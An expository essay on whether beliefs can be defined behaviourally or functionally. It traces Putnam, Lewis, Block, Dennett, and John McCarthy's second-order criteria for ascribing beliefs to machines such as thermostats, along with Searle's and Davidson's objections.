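This is a good defence of the claim that beliefs are dispositions, but not of the definitions, because "12 volts" does not mean "2 amperes". It also explains why single tests often work. An electrician can calculate the voltage from the current once she knows the resistance. Similarly, Tolman could infer a rat's expectation from a single run through his maze because he had kept the rat hungry and so knew what it wanted.

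### Hidden pain, criteria and symptoms

By the 1960s few philosophers still thought that anyone could translate talk of mental states into talk of behaviour. Many held a weaker view, that the meanings of mental words guarantee at least some link with behaviour, such as that people in pain normally wince or cry out. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, rejected this too. He described a community of "super-spartans" who, for ideological reasons, have trained themselves never to wince, scream or grit their teeth, and who mention their pains only in pleasant, calm voices. He then imagined their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", who will not even admit to being in pain and pretend not to know the word. These people are in pain and know it, so they have a belief, that they are in pain, which none of their behaviour reveals.

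A behaviourist could object that nobody would be able to tell the super-super-spartans from people who really feel no pain. Putnam answered that evidence other than behaviour could distinguish them. He imagined scientists detecting waves from human brains that a simple code turns into English sentences matching what people are thinking. If the same code turns a super-super-spartan's waves into complaints about pain, the best explanation is that he is in pain. Putnam did not define pain by these waves, though. He also imagined a second kind of wave, found only in the super-super-spartans, which decodes into gloating about how the first kind has fooled everyone. Scientists who found it would have to reconsider whether the first kind showed pain.

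Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished between criteria and symptoms. A criterion is a sign whose connection with a thing is part of what the word for that thing means. A symptom is a sign that people have learned from experience to associate with the thing. Some of his followers argued that behaviour must supply criteria for mental states, because otherwise nobody could have found out which symptoms go with them. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied in a 1965 article that these followers had overlooked how scientists use theories. Physicists infer that charged particles are present from trails of droplets in a cloud chamber, because a theory about particles explains the trails. The trails are not part of what "particle" means, and nobody first observed the particles and then noticed that trails went with them. Chihara and Fodor thought that people may infer each other's mental states similarly,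 by using a network of beliefs, desires and feelings to explain what others do.

Putnam compared pain to polio. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus that causes it, they said that some patients who had shown every symptom had never had polio. This was not a contradiction, because they had been using "polio" to mean whatever disease normally produced those symptoms, rather than the symptoms themselves. Putnam thought that "pain" similarly refers to something that normally causes winces and cries, and wrote that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects".

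### Functional roles

If a belief is a cause of behaviour, we can ask what sort of thing that cause is. Geach had pressed Ryle on this, writing that a physicist would be impatient with anyone who told her that magnetised iron is simply iron that would behave in certain ways, and that she therefore should not look for how it differs from unmagnetised iron. Place replies that Ryle was explaining what words like "belief" mean and left the causes to science. Putnam wanted an account of mental states that allowed for inner causes without tying the states to one kind of brain.

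Putnam's answer became known as functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, outputs and other states. Putnam's first model was the Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a table. For each state and input, the table specifies an output and the next state. A photocopier that charges 20 pence a copy follows a simple table of this kind.

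| | Receives a 10p coin | Receives a 20p coin |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | No copy; goes to state 2 | One copy; stays in state 1 |
| State 2 | One copy; goes to state 1 | One copy and 10p change; goes to state 1 |

The table defines state 2 completely, though we could also describe it as "has taken 10p towards the next copy". A 10p coin produces a copy in state 2 but not in state 1, so no rule linking coins directly to copies can describe the machine. The table also doesn't specify what state 2 consists of. In one photocopier it may be a raised lever, and in another an electric charge in a chip. The lever and the charge are realizers of the state, and philosophers call a state that can have different realizers multiply realizable. Putnam made the same claim about preferences. We can learn that a creature prefers A to B without learning whether its chemistry is based on carbon or silicon, or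 how it would behave if its other preferences and beliefs were different.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) says the simplest version of the theory identifies mental states with the total states of a Turing machine. But a machine is in only one total state at a time, while a person has many beliefs and desires at once. To define a single belief, we need a way to define many interacting states together.

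### Defining a belief and a desire together

In 1972 David Lewis used a detective story to explain how mental states can be defined by their roles. A detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y and Z met in a bar the week before, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but the story tells them enough to identify all three by what they did to Body and with each other. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are like the people in this story. Everyday psychology describes how they arise, how they affect one another and what they make people do, so for him a belief is whatever fills the role described for it.

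To see how this works, take a machine in someone's hall that hands its owner an umbrella at the front door. Let R mean that rain hits the window, W that the owner puts on a good suit, G that the owner opens the front door to go out, and U that the machine hands over an umbrella. Our toy theory has one belief and one desire. B is the machine's belief that it is raining, and D is its desire to keep its owner dry. The theory says that

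R causes B,
W causes D,
and whenever G happens, U happens if and only if the machine is in both B and D.

Call the whole theory T(B, D). To get its Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, we replace the two mental terms with variables and say that some states or other fit:

∃X ∃Y [(R causes X) ∧ (W causes Y) ∧ (G → (U ↔ (X ∧ Y)))].

In words, the machine has two states, one that rain on the window causes and one that the suit causes, and it hands over an umbrella at the door exactly when it is in both. The sentence mentions rain, a suit, a door and an umbrella, but contains no mental words. If we abbreviate the part in square brackets as T(X, Y), we can now define both mental terms:

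the machine believes that it is raining ↔ ∃X ∃Y [T(X, Y) ∧ the machine is in X]
the machine wants to keep its owner dry ↔ ∃X ∃Y [T(X, Y) ∧ the machine is in Y].

Two different machines can satisfy the Ramsey sentence. In the first, a computer writes a 1 in memory cell 7 when its camera detects rain on the window, and a 1 in cell 12 when a wardrobe sensor detects that the suit is gone. When the front door opens, the program reads both cells and releases an umbrella if each contains a 1. The second machine is mechanical. Rain running off the window fills a cup, whose weight pulls down a brass lever, and taking the suit off its hook lets a spring raise a wooden lever. Opening the door pushes a rod that tips out an umbrella, but only if the brass lever is down and the wooden one is up. X is a 1 in cell 7 in the electronic machine and the lowered position of the brass lever in the mechanical one.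 Lewis identified the belief with the realizer, so for him it would be different in each machine, whereas Putnam identified it with the functional state the two machines share.

Chisholm showed that we can't define the belief first and then the desire, or the desire first and then the belief. Lewis defined them simultaneously, much as we can solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 together, although neither equation alone gives us x. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this kind of analysis may avoid Chisholm's objection.

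The method also shows what a single test of the hall machine can establish. If the door opens and no umbrella appears, the machine may lack the belief, the desire or both. If the tester has first taken the suit off its hook, she knows the machine has the desire, and she can then use the umbrella to check for the belief. She can rely on this test because she knows the rest of the theory.

Few people will accept that the brass lever is a belief about rain. A functionalist can reply that three clauses are far too few. Someone who believes it is raining also expects wet pavements, drops the belief on seeing a clear sky, and can combine it with thousands of other beliefs. The full theory would have to include all these connections, and no pair of levers would satisfy it.

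### Block's look-up machine

Functionalists count inner states as part of what belief is. Block described a machine to show that even a long and varied conversation might not expose something that was not thinking. A critic who overlooked this possibility might think that such a conversation would be test enough, and that functionalists had no need to include inner states.

Before criticising Turing's test, Ned Block made it as strong as possible. He considered defining conversational intelligence as the *capacity* to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person and a clever person who pretends to be stupid both have that capacity, so neither is a counterexample. The definition also does not depend on a judge's skill in choosing questions, because it covers every possible remark.

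Block imagines a team of programmers who go through the finite number of conversations that someone could type in an hour. They keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps because they are what his Aunt Bertha would say, and record them on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way for an hour. The machine will always reply sensibly, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies came from the programmers.

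Nobody could build this machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and he assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which far exceeds the number of particles in the universe. Arranging the conversations as a branching tree, with shared openings stored only once, saves a great deal of space but not nearly enough. Block replies that the size does not matter to his argument. If someone claims that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to converse sensibly, then one possible machine with the capacity and without the intelligence refutes the claim. Conversation may still be good evidence, because nobody will ever meet such a machine, and a judge who has had a good hour's conversation can safely rule it out.

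Some critics said that Block was merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answered with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. People who learn this stop taking his play as a sign of intelligence, without changing what they mean by "intelligent". Others objected that the machine can cope only with tests of limited length. Block replied that this is also true of people, because they die.

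In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different response, which was to require that an intelligent system produce its sensible replies without a combinatorial explosion, meaning without storage or searching that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block welcomed this as a surrender, because the new condition concerns how the machine works inside, and anyone who adopts it no longer defines intelligence by behaviour alone.

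In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, Sloman (1985) raises a more practical worry about look-up tables. A programmer might anticipate every question in a set of tests, so that the table passes them all. The table might still produce "nasty surprises" later, because a finite number of tests cannot establish what a system would do in cases nobody has tried. This argument applies to every table that someone could actually build and, to a lesser degree, to more flexible programs, but not to Block's imaginary machine, which by stipulation has an answer to everything anyone could type within the hour. Sloman concludes that we need to know how a system produces its answers before we rely on it.

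A machine that looks up its answers could still have beliefs. The library's stored-record program looks things up, but deleting its one stored sentence changes both its answers and its handling of bookings. In Block's machine, the reply that the branch is closed on Mondays appears separately in an astronomical number of recorded conversations. The machine stays consistent through the hour only because the programmers discarded the conversations in which it would have contradicted itself. If the branch started to open on Mondays, they would have to replace the reply everywhere it occurs on the tape. Nothing in the machine functions as a belief that could be changed once and affect all its replies.

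### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett kept closer to behaviour than the functionalists did, but he considered the whole pattern of behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981) he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act reasonably on those beliefs and desires. People constantly use this method on each other, and Dennett says it also works on animals and chess computers.

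Dennett's position is a form of interpretationism, on which a system believes p if and only if p appears among its beliefs in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. Nobody can apply this criterion as a single test of one answer or one act, because an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, and one piece of behaviour can always fit a different combination.

Dennett considers the objection that his view makes everything a believer. A lectern, for example, seems to do exactly what it would do if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that we learn nothing by attributing these states to the lectern, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and computers, the intentional stance often lets us make predictions that we could not practically make otherwise.

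This invites a second objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, that people may be believers only from the viewpoint of observers with limited abilities. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without using the intentional stance. Dennett replies that they could still miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. They might correctly predict the finger movements and sound waves by which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss the pattern if they did not see that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

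Dennett also accepts that the pattern has gaps. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well. In such cases, he says, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are items stored in the brain would expect facts about the brain to determine which interpretation is right.

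Block's machine is awkward for Dennett because an observer could predict it very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, with all her opinions. This is presumably why Dennett added a condition about how a system produces its replies. *True Believers* argues that the intentional stance already severely limits what can be inside a believer, because only a complicated system could behave flexibly enough to be worth interpreting at length.

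### Which theory, and which content

Functionalists disagree about which theory defines the roles. Lewis used everyday psychology, the things that everyone knows about beliefs and desires. Others preferred whatever theory scientific psychology eventually arrives at, but that theory may exclude too much. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do, but psychologists discover that their minds process information quite differently. If human psychology defines belief, the Martians have none, and Block calls a similar verdict about intelligence "crude human chauvinism". Everyday psychology, on the other hand, may include too much. Block also imagines a body that behaves like a person because a crowd of tiny people inside it act out the person's inner states, each doing one small job. The states have the right causes and effects, yet he doubts that the whole system has a mind.

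The library's five programs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the theory covers only answers and bookings, all five have a state with the role of believing that the branch is closed on Mondays. If it also requires a believer to keep the belief when cut off from its source, the program that consults head office stops qualifying as soon as the network fails. If it requires a believer to be able to combine the belief with new information, the program with the built-in procedure probably doesn't qualify either. A researcher who wants to count the believers has to decide which of these connections are essential, because she can't find that out by examining the programs.

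Philosophers also dispute whether a role is enough to fix what a belief is about. The brass lever in the mechanical umbrella machine goes down when water fills a cup. We said the lever represents rain, but it would also go down if a neighbour's sprinkler hit the window. Nothing in the machine makes its state a mistaken belief about rain instead of a correct belief about water on the glass.

Dennett illustrates the problem with a thermostat. We may say that it believes the room is too cold, but with a different sensor and switch the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can now reach the same belief by several routes. He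 also lets it choose its fuel and check the weather stripping, which gives it more uses for the belief. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the device could do without internal changes. Eventually, Dennett says, only one interpretation is practical, although others always remain possible in principle.

Putnam himself came to doubt that a person's inner states alone could determine what she believes. In 1975 he described a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a chemical other than H₂O that nobody there can tell from water. Someone on Earth and her double there could have inner states with exactly the same roles, but Putnam argued that when each says "water is wet", they are talking about different liquids. Many philosophers concluded that their beliefs differ too. Functionalists can accommodate this by counting a state's relation to the surrounding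 liquid as part of its role, but then even a complete record of what happens inside a machine will not always show what it believes.

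## 1972–1983: John McCarthy on ascribing beliefs to machines

Putnam and Lewis wanted to know what people's mental states are, and they used machines mainly as examples. John McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to build programs that could cope with everyday life. He had to decide whether to design them around inputs and outputs or around beliefs.

McCarthy (1972), in *Are Beliefs an Epi-phenomenon?*, compared two approaches. In the stimulus-response approach, scientists treat the brain as a black box that receives inputs and emits outputs, and add internal states only to keep track of how past inputs affect later outputs. In the other, they describe a person or a robot as having beliefs about the world, other people and its own goals. McCarthy did not think the choice between them was a dispute about facts. If John believes that Fred is at home, that is a fact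 about John's brain, and a behaviourist will try to restate it as a fact about how John is apt to behave. But scientists who think in terms of beliefs may come up with different theories and programs from those of behaviourists, and McCarthy thought experience would show which were better.

McCarthy argued that many important facts are "much more stable than our ways of getting information about them". His example was a bank balance. You can read it on a statement, hear it by telephone or compute it from your cheques and deposits. However people learn their balance, it affects many of their decisions, since they go to a lot of trouble to raise it and give up attractive things to avoid lowering it. Suppose there are three ways to learn the balance and ten decisions that depend on it. A theory that links each source directly to each decision needs 30 links. A theory that links the three sources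 to a belief about the balance, and that belief to the ten decisions, needs only 13. If the bank closes its telephone line, this theory loses one link instead of ten.

McCarthy added that he had never gone to jail for writing a cheque, so he had no direct experience to confirm that something bad would happen if he paid for a new twin-engine aeroplane by cheque. He was still sure that it would, and surer than anyone was about how brains represent such information. Similarly, a robot's designer can be certain that the robot must represent this fact somehow long before she decides how.

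McCarthy accepted part of the operationalist's case. He wrote that one can usually reword a theory that has any connection with observation so that its basic concepts have operational definitions, and that doing so may reveal unnecessary parts of the theory. But when scientists change a theory, the relations among its concepts often stay the same while the concepts' connection with observation changes drastically. He had in mind the changing definitions of the units of time and length.

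### The case against behavioural and operational definitions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy first considers why anyone would ascribe beliefs to a program when they have all its code. They could in principle predict everything it does by simulating it, but they usually cannot observe its current state, and the simulation might be a billion times too slow. No finite number of simulations can establish a general statement about its behavior either. Ascribing beliefs is often more practical. For example, a user may complain that a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, will not run his program. The system may believe that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. A repairer can often test these hypotheses while understanding surprisingly little of the code.

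McCarthy grants that behavioural definitions are cautious, because they do not postulate states that nobody can observe. But one mental quality, such as politeness, can stop another from showing in behaviour. He thinks philosophers can overcome particular difficulties of this kind, though "an impression of vagueness remains". He also imagines a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer, who would make no progress by defining its qualities one at a time by its behaviour. The behaviourist would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure together, and then test the predictions that follow from all three.

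McCarthy also argues that even people who propose operational definitions do not take them seriously. Suppose some physicists and philosophers become attached to a definition of length that involves a certain platinum bar. A critic later points out a defect and proposes a change, and they accept it. If the old definition had expressed what they meant by "length", they would have rejected the change, saying that the new concept might be useful but was not length. McCarthy concludes that the concept of length is more stable than any operational definition of it.

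Russell had made a similar point against Bridgman. An operationalist could answer that the physicists knowingly replaced one concept with a more convenient one, but that would not explain why they still use the lengths they measured with the old bar.

McCarthy calls his next argument, an "argument from design", "the clincher for AI". A programmer builds certain mental qualities into a program's structure to get the behaviour she wants, but those qualities are only one of many ways to get it, and the program does not always behave as intended. For example, the library's five booking programs behave alike, but only one of them stores the sentence "The branch is closed on Mondays". If a fault in that program's printing routine stopped it from answering, its programmer would repair the routine and would have no reason to think the sentence had gone. The argument shows that a programmer choosing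 between structures cannot describe her choice by the behaviour they all share, but it does not show that the other four programs lack the belief.

For support McCarthy quotes *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages* (1955), in which Carnap compared testing a robot's behaviour with studying its structure. Carnap starts with a car. To find out whether it can accelerate at a certain rate when it is travelling at 10 miles an hour, a tester can drive it, or she can study the motor and calculate the answer from the laws of physics. Carnap's robot can look at an object or read a description of one, and it answers yes, no or neither when someone asks whether a given word applies. An investigator can show it one object after another or, if she has the blueprint, calculate how it would answer, even about a unicorn, which nobody could show it. Carnap thought studying the structure was the more powerful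 method because it can supply a general answer.

Carnap compared two ways to find out how a robot is disposed to respond. With either method, what the robot means by a word depends on those responses. McCarthy went further, because he wanted to define a machine's beliefs by its state.

### From one machine to all machines

McCarthy thinks a direct definition of belief is possible for a single machine whose structure we know. He uses a belief predicate, B(s,p), to mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. The sentences belong to the observer's language, so a machine can believe "The room is too cold" without containing any English. In the 1972 memo, McCarthy made the same point about a dog, which can believe that its master is holding the ball behind his back even though it has no language.

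Let p be "The branch is closed on Mondays". A technician at the library could write these rules for three of the programs:

Let B(s,p) mean that a machine in state s believes p, where p is the sentence "This branch is closed on Mondays". Under a stored-record test, B(s,p) is true exactly when the machine's memory in state s contains p. Under an inference test, it is true exactly when the memory contains "Every northern branch is closed on Mondays" and "This branch is northern", which together imply p. Under a calculation test, it is true exactly when Monday's closing time minus Monday's opening time is 0 in state s.

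McCarthy calls this kind of rule a first-order structural definition and describes it as ad hoc. Each rule may work well for its own program, but fails on the others. If the technician applied the stored-record rule to the calculation program, she would find no belief.

A general definition would need a predicate B(W,M,s,p) that determines, for any machine M in any world W, whether M believes p in state s. The predicate must include the world because the machine's state alone may not determine what it believes. For example, the branch program that relies on an outside source stores nothing about Mondays, so whether it will answer "closed" depends on a computer at head office. McCarthy writes that he does not see how to give such a definition and thinks it is impossible. He does not prove this, but he hopes logicians will find a theorem showing that some second-order definitions cannot be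 reduced to first-order ones.

McCarthy illustrates the difficulty with imaginary robots in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells can work as computers and copy themselves, and McCarthy's robots are built from such patterns. A robot that knew the rule, which is the whole physics of its world, still could not derive how the other robots think, because the rule allows infinitely many ways to build a robot. A general belief predicate would have to pick out the beliefs of every possible robot.

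McCarthy therefore sets standards for belief predicates and leaves it to others to write the predicates. β(W,M,B) means that B is a good belief predicate for the machine M in the world W. McCarthy calls a predicate good if it fits our ideas of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false. β is second-order because it applies to the predicate B, which itself applies to states and sentences. The standards do not list the machine's beliefs, but people can use them to challenge a proposed predicate.

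His main criteria for a good predicate are these:

- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in as messages or observations, and the whole set should not change too quickly.
- They are as consistent as possible, although McCarthy expects that we will sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to people and machines.
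- They make the machine's behaviour rational. If we count some of its beliefs as goals, such as "It would be good if the room were warmer", the machine should do what it believes will achieve them.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we are also attributing to it a goal that involves lying.
- They are economical. Of two predicates that explain the machine equally well, the better one attributes fewer beliefs, and beliefs that change less.

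McCarthy adds that we will sometimes want to ascribe to a machine beliefs about its own mind, such as the belief that it does not know how to get to Boston.

Several predicates may meet these standards for one machine. McCarthy suggests that the machine believes p if all the "reasonably good" ones agree that it does:

M believes p in state s ↔ ∀B [β(W,M,B) → B(s,p)].

Read literally, this formula has the flaw that Carnap found in the simple definition of "soluble". If no predicate is good for a machine, the condition holds for every sentence, so the machine counts as believing everything. McCarthy points out that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that a good predicate exists, so a careful version must also require one. Stones don't raise this problem, because the predicate that gives a stone no beliefs is good.

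### A thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy tries out his criteria on a thermostat. He concedes that we can understand one without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who think attributing beliefs to machines is sloppy. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heat on at 19 and off at 21, and leave it unchanged in between.

McCarthy gives the thermostat the goal that the room should be OK. His simplest predicate allows it only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also mentions a slightly more complex predicate, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. We can call the first the comfort predicate and the second the temperature predicate. The table applies his criteria to both.

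| Criterion | Comfort predicate | Temperature predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Has nothing to infer | Must also include "The room is too cold" at 18 degrees |
| Reasonable change | Beliefs change with the thermometer | Beliefs change with the thermometer and the dial |
| Consistency | One belief at a time | No conflicts |
| Rational action | Explains every signal to the furnace | Explains every signal to the furnace |
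| Sincere assertion | Does not apply, since a thermostat sends only commands | Does not apply |
| Economy | Three possible beliefs, which seldom change | Many possible beliefs, one of which changes with every degree |

The comfort predicate is more economical than beliefs about the temperature, but McCarthy says it is not clear which is better. He would attribute beliefs about the temperature if we want to allow for errors in the thermometer. A repairer could then say that the thermostat believes it is 20 degrees when it is really 16, and that its belief about what the temperature should be is correct. She would know to replace the thermometer rather than adjust the dial.

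Suppose both predicates are reasonably good and the room is at 18 degrees. Under the comfort predicate, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold. Under the temperature predicate, it believes that the temperature is 18, that it should be 20, and, as an obvious consequence, that the room is too cold. The only belief the two predicates share is that the room is too cold, so by McCarthy's rule that is what the thermostat believes. If we had left out the obvious consequence, the predicates would have shared no beliefs, and the thermostat would have had none.

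The criteria also exclude silly predicates. We could add "Wellington won the battle of Waterloo" to the comfort predicate in every state. Call the original B₁ and the enlarged version B₂. Then

∀s ∀p (B₁(s,p) → B₂(s,p)),

but not the other way round, and B₁ explains everything that B₂ does. In such a case McCarthy prefers B₁. A reversed predicate is harder to exclude. It says that in a cold room the thermostat believes the room is too hot, and also believes that furnaces cool rooms, so that turning on the furnace still looks rational. This predicate fits the behaviour and is perfectly consistent. It does badly on economy, because it needs the extra belief about furnaces, and on reasonable change, because a low reading is no reason to conclude that a room is too hot.

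McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat is of "modest intellectual benefit." The benefit grows if we consider every possible thermostat, because the beliefs stay the same even though thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways. Talking about beliefs also helped him when his own house was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the actual cause was a stuck valve that prevented a controller from turning off the hot water.

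He also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. If "it believes the room is too cold" meant "it turns on the furnace", this thermostat could no longer believe the room is too cold. McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since that might help someone fix it. A repairer who accepts this can ignore the sensor and look for a break further along. McCarthy says we are entitled to treat the object as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts.

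That description assumes a theory of how heating systems normally work. McCarthy thinks that some mental concepts have meaning only within such an approximate theory. He illustrates this with two ski instructors who disagree about why a man fell. One says the man would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames him for not putting his weight on his downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier's knees and weight are separate things, so that one can change while the other stays the same. In the same way, a repairer can say what the thermostat would do if its wires were intact. McCarthy warns that a useful concept may seem to disappear when examined more closely than its theory allows.

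### Vague criteria and double meanings

McCarthy admits that his criteria are vague. He does not say how obvious a consequence must be, or what to do when the most economical predicate is not the most consistent. He thinks the vagueness would be a serious fault if very different predicates could satisfy the criteria for the same machine. He doubts that this happens with systems of practical interest, because otherwise we would keep running into ambiguities about what our acquaintances believe.

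McCarthy compares the problem to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker guesses the kind of cipher and the meaning of parts of the message, and she stops when her guesses turn the whole text into a plausible message. She never proves that no other solution exists, but two different solutions are almost never found unless the cryptogram is very short. β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher, and B to the particular cipher.

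McCarthy (1986) returned to the argument in a letter to Dennett, citing the mathematician Claude Shannon's work on why double solutions are so improbable. The numbers are easy to estimate. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, which is about 2⁸⁸. English is so predictable that, on a common estimate, each further letter of text leaves only about one in nine of the wrong keys still producing sensible English. After n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still work is roughly

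2^(88 − 3.2n).

For a simple substitution cipher with 10 letters of text, the expected number of wrong keys that produce readable English is about 2⁵⁶, so the text could mean almost anything. The expected number falls to about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion, when the text has 40 letters.

The estimate assumes that a wrong key produces random output, so it leaves out keys that are nearly right. McCarthy gave Dennett an example with two solutions, the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter m occurs only once in it and f not at all, so a codebreaker could just as well read "fort" for "mort" and conclude that the prisoner is strong. McCarthy allowed for cases like this, in which only a minor detail is undetermined.

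The cryptogram analogy works best for complicated machines. A program that answers thousands of questions and acts on the answers resembles a long cryptogram, and a wrong interpretation of it will soon produce nonsense. A thermostat with three states resembles a very short one, which more than one interpretation can fit. This is consistent with Dennett's observation that the same device could control the level of water in a tank. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a cryptogram has a right answer, the message somebody wrote, while whether a machine's beliefs have one is among the things people dispute.

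McCarthy describes a case where there would be a right answer. If programmers build a machine that stores its information as sentences and decides what to do by drawing inferences from them, a good second-order definition should approve the predicate according to which the machine believes those sentences. He writes that we would be "somewhat embarassed" if the definition approved an entirely different set of beliefs just as strongly. He did not carry out this check, and his criteria would have to be more exact before anyone could.

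### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat example refuted McCarthy's view, though he admired McCarthy's courage. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy answered that it had three beliefs: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was "just right".

In 1980 Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from facts, such as that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that any theory denying these facts is false. He wrote that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that a thermostat could not have beliefs of any of these kinds. He also thought that if thermostats have beliefs, minds are everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.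 In his view, whether something has a mind must be a fact about that thing, because otherwise an observer could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never said all machinery believes things. He held that we should attribute beliefs to a system only when that is the easiest way to express someone's knowledge about it, and that the beliefs should satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, a parent might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy considered this a proper use of ideas the child already has. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with no members or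 one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

McCarthy's reply answers Searle's complaint that minds would be everywhere. In the 1979 paper, McCarthy had already noted that it is hard to attribute beliefs or goals to a car, although a car is more complicated than a thermostat. Under his criteria, an observer also has no reason to attribute beliefs to a hurricane, since doing so would not help her predict its path. But McCarthy's standard depends on what some person knows and finds useful. Searle wanted a fact about the thermostat that does not depend on anybody's knowledge, and McCarthy did not offer one.

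Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, partly sides with Searle. He reads McCarthy as defining a belief narrowly, as roughly something inside a system that varies with the truth of a statement about the world. Searle's broader definition includes the many other features that usually accompany human beliefs. Armstrong thinks the disagreement is about more than terminology, because the important question is whether a machine with beliefs in McCarthy's sense could reason as people do. A system could meet the narrow definition and have none of those other features. He cites the failure of early symbol-manipulating AI as evidence that the narrow definition was not enough. But he does not think a machine would need everything on Searle's list, such as nervous beliefs.

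Armstrong's summary leaves out most of McCarthy's criteria, which also concern inference, consistency and action. A thermostat passes the tests of inference and consistency only because it has too few beliefs for much to go wrong. Armstrong is therefore right that its passing would not help predict how well it reasons. The criteria are more informative about a machine with thousands of beliefs, because it has many more ways to fail them.

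### Davidson on physical definitions

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different objection, which applied to people as much as to machines. In "The Material Mind" (1973) he imagined an artificial man whose physical structure we know in detail, and argued that we still could not define the man's mental states in physical terms. He concluded that psychology does not reduce to the physical sciences in any important sense. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes strongly agreed with this conclusion but rejected many of Davidson's detailed arguments.

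The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the form of the laws that Davidson thought impossible:

∀x (x is in M ↔ x is in P),

where M is a mental state and P a physical one. He was not suggesting that minds contain anything non-physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, he held that thoughts and actions are physical, but that no science can provide exceptionless laws for predicting or explaining them.

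McCarthy accepts one version of the conclusion. He agrees that computer science does not reduce to physics either, in the sense that engineers can make the same computer from relays or electronic gates, so physics does not determine which programs exist. He replies to the rest that Davidson's arguments rule out first-order structural definitions but not second-order ones. This is a fair reply, since β does not equate a belief with any physical state. But it also concedes a good deal, and it leaves the two men disagreeing more about what counts as a definition than about belief. Davidson could accept β and still deny that anyone has defined belief physically, because the standards in β include consistency and rational action, which are not physical properties.

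### Ascriptionism

By 1983 McCarthy was less interested in defining belief. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) gives an example of how people already ascribe beliefs to machines. A customer says that a bank's teller machine thinks he doesn't have enough money in his account because it doesn't yet know about the deposit he made that morning. The remark explains why the machine refuses him and suggests that he might be able to withdraw money later.

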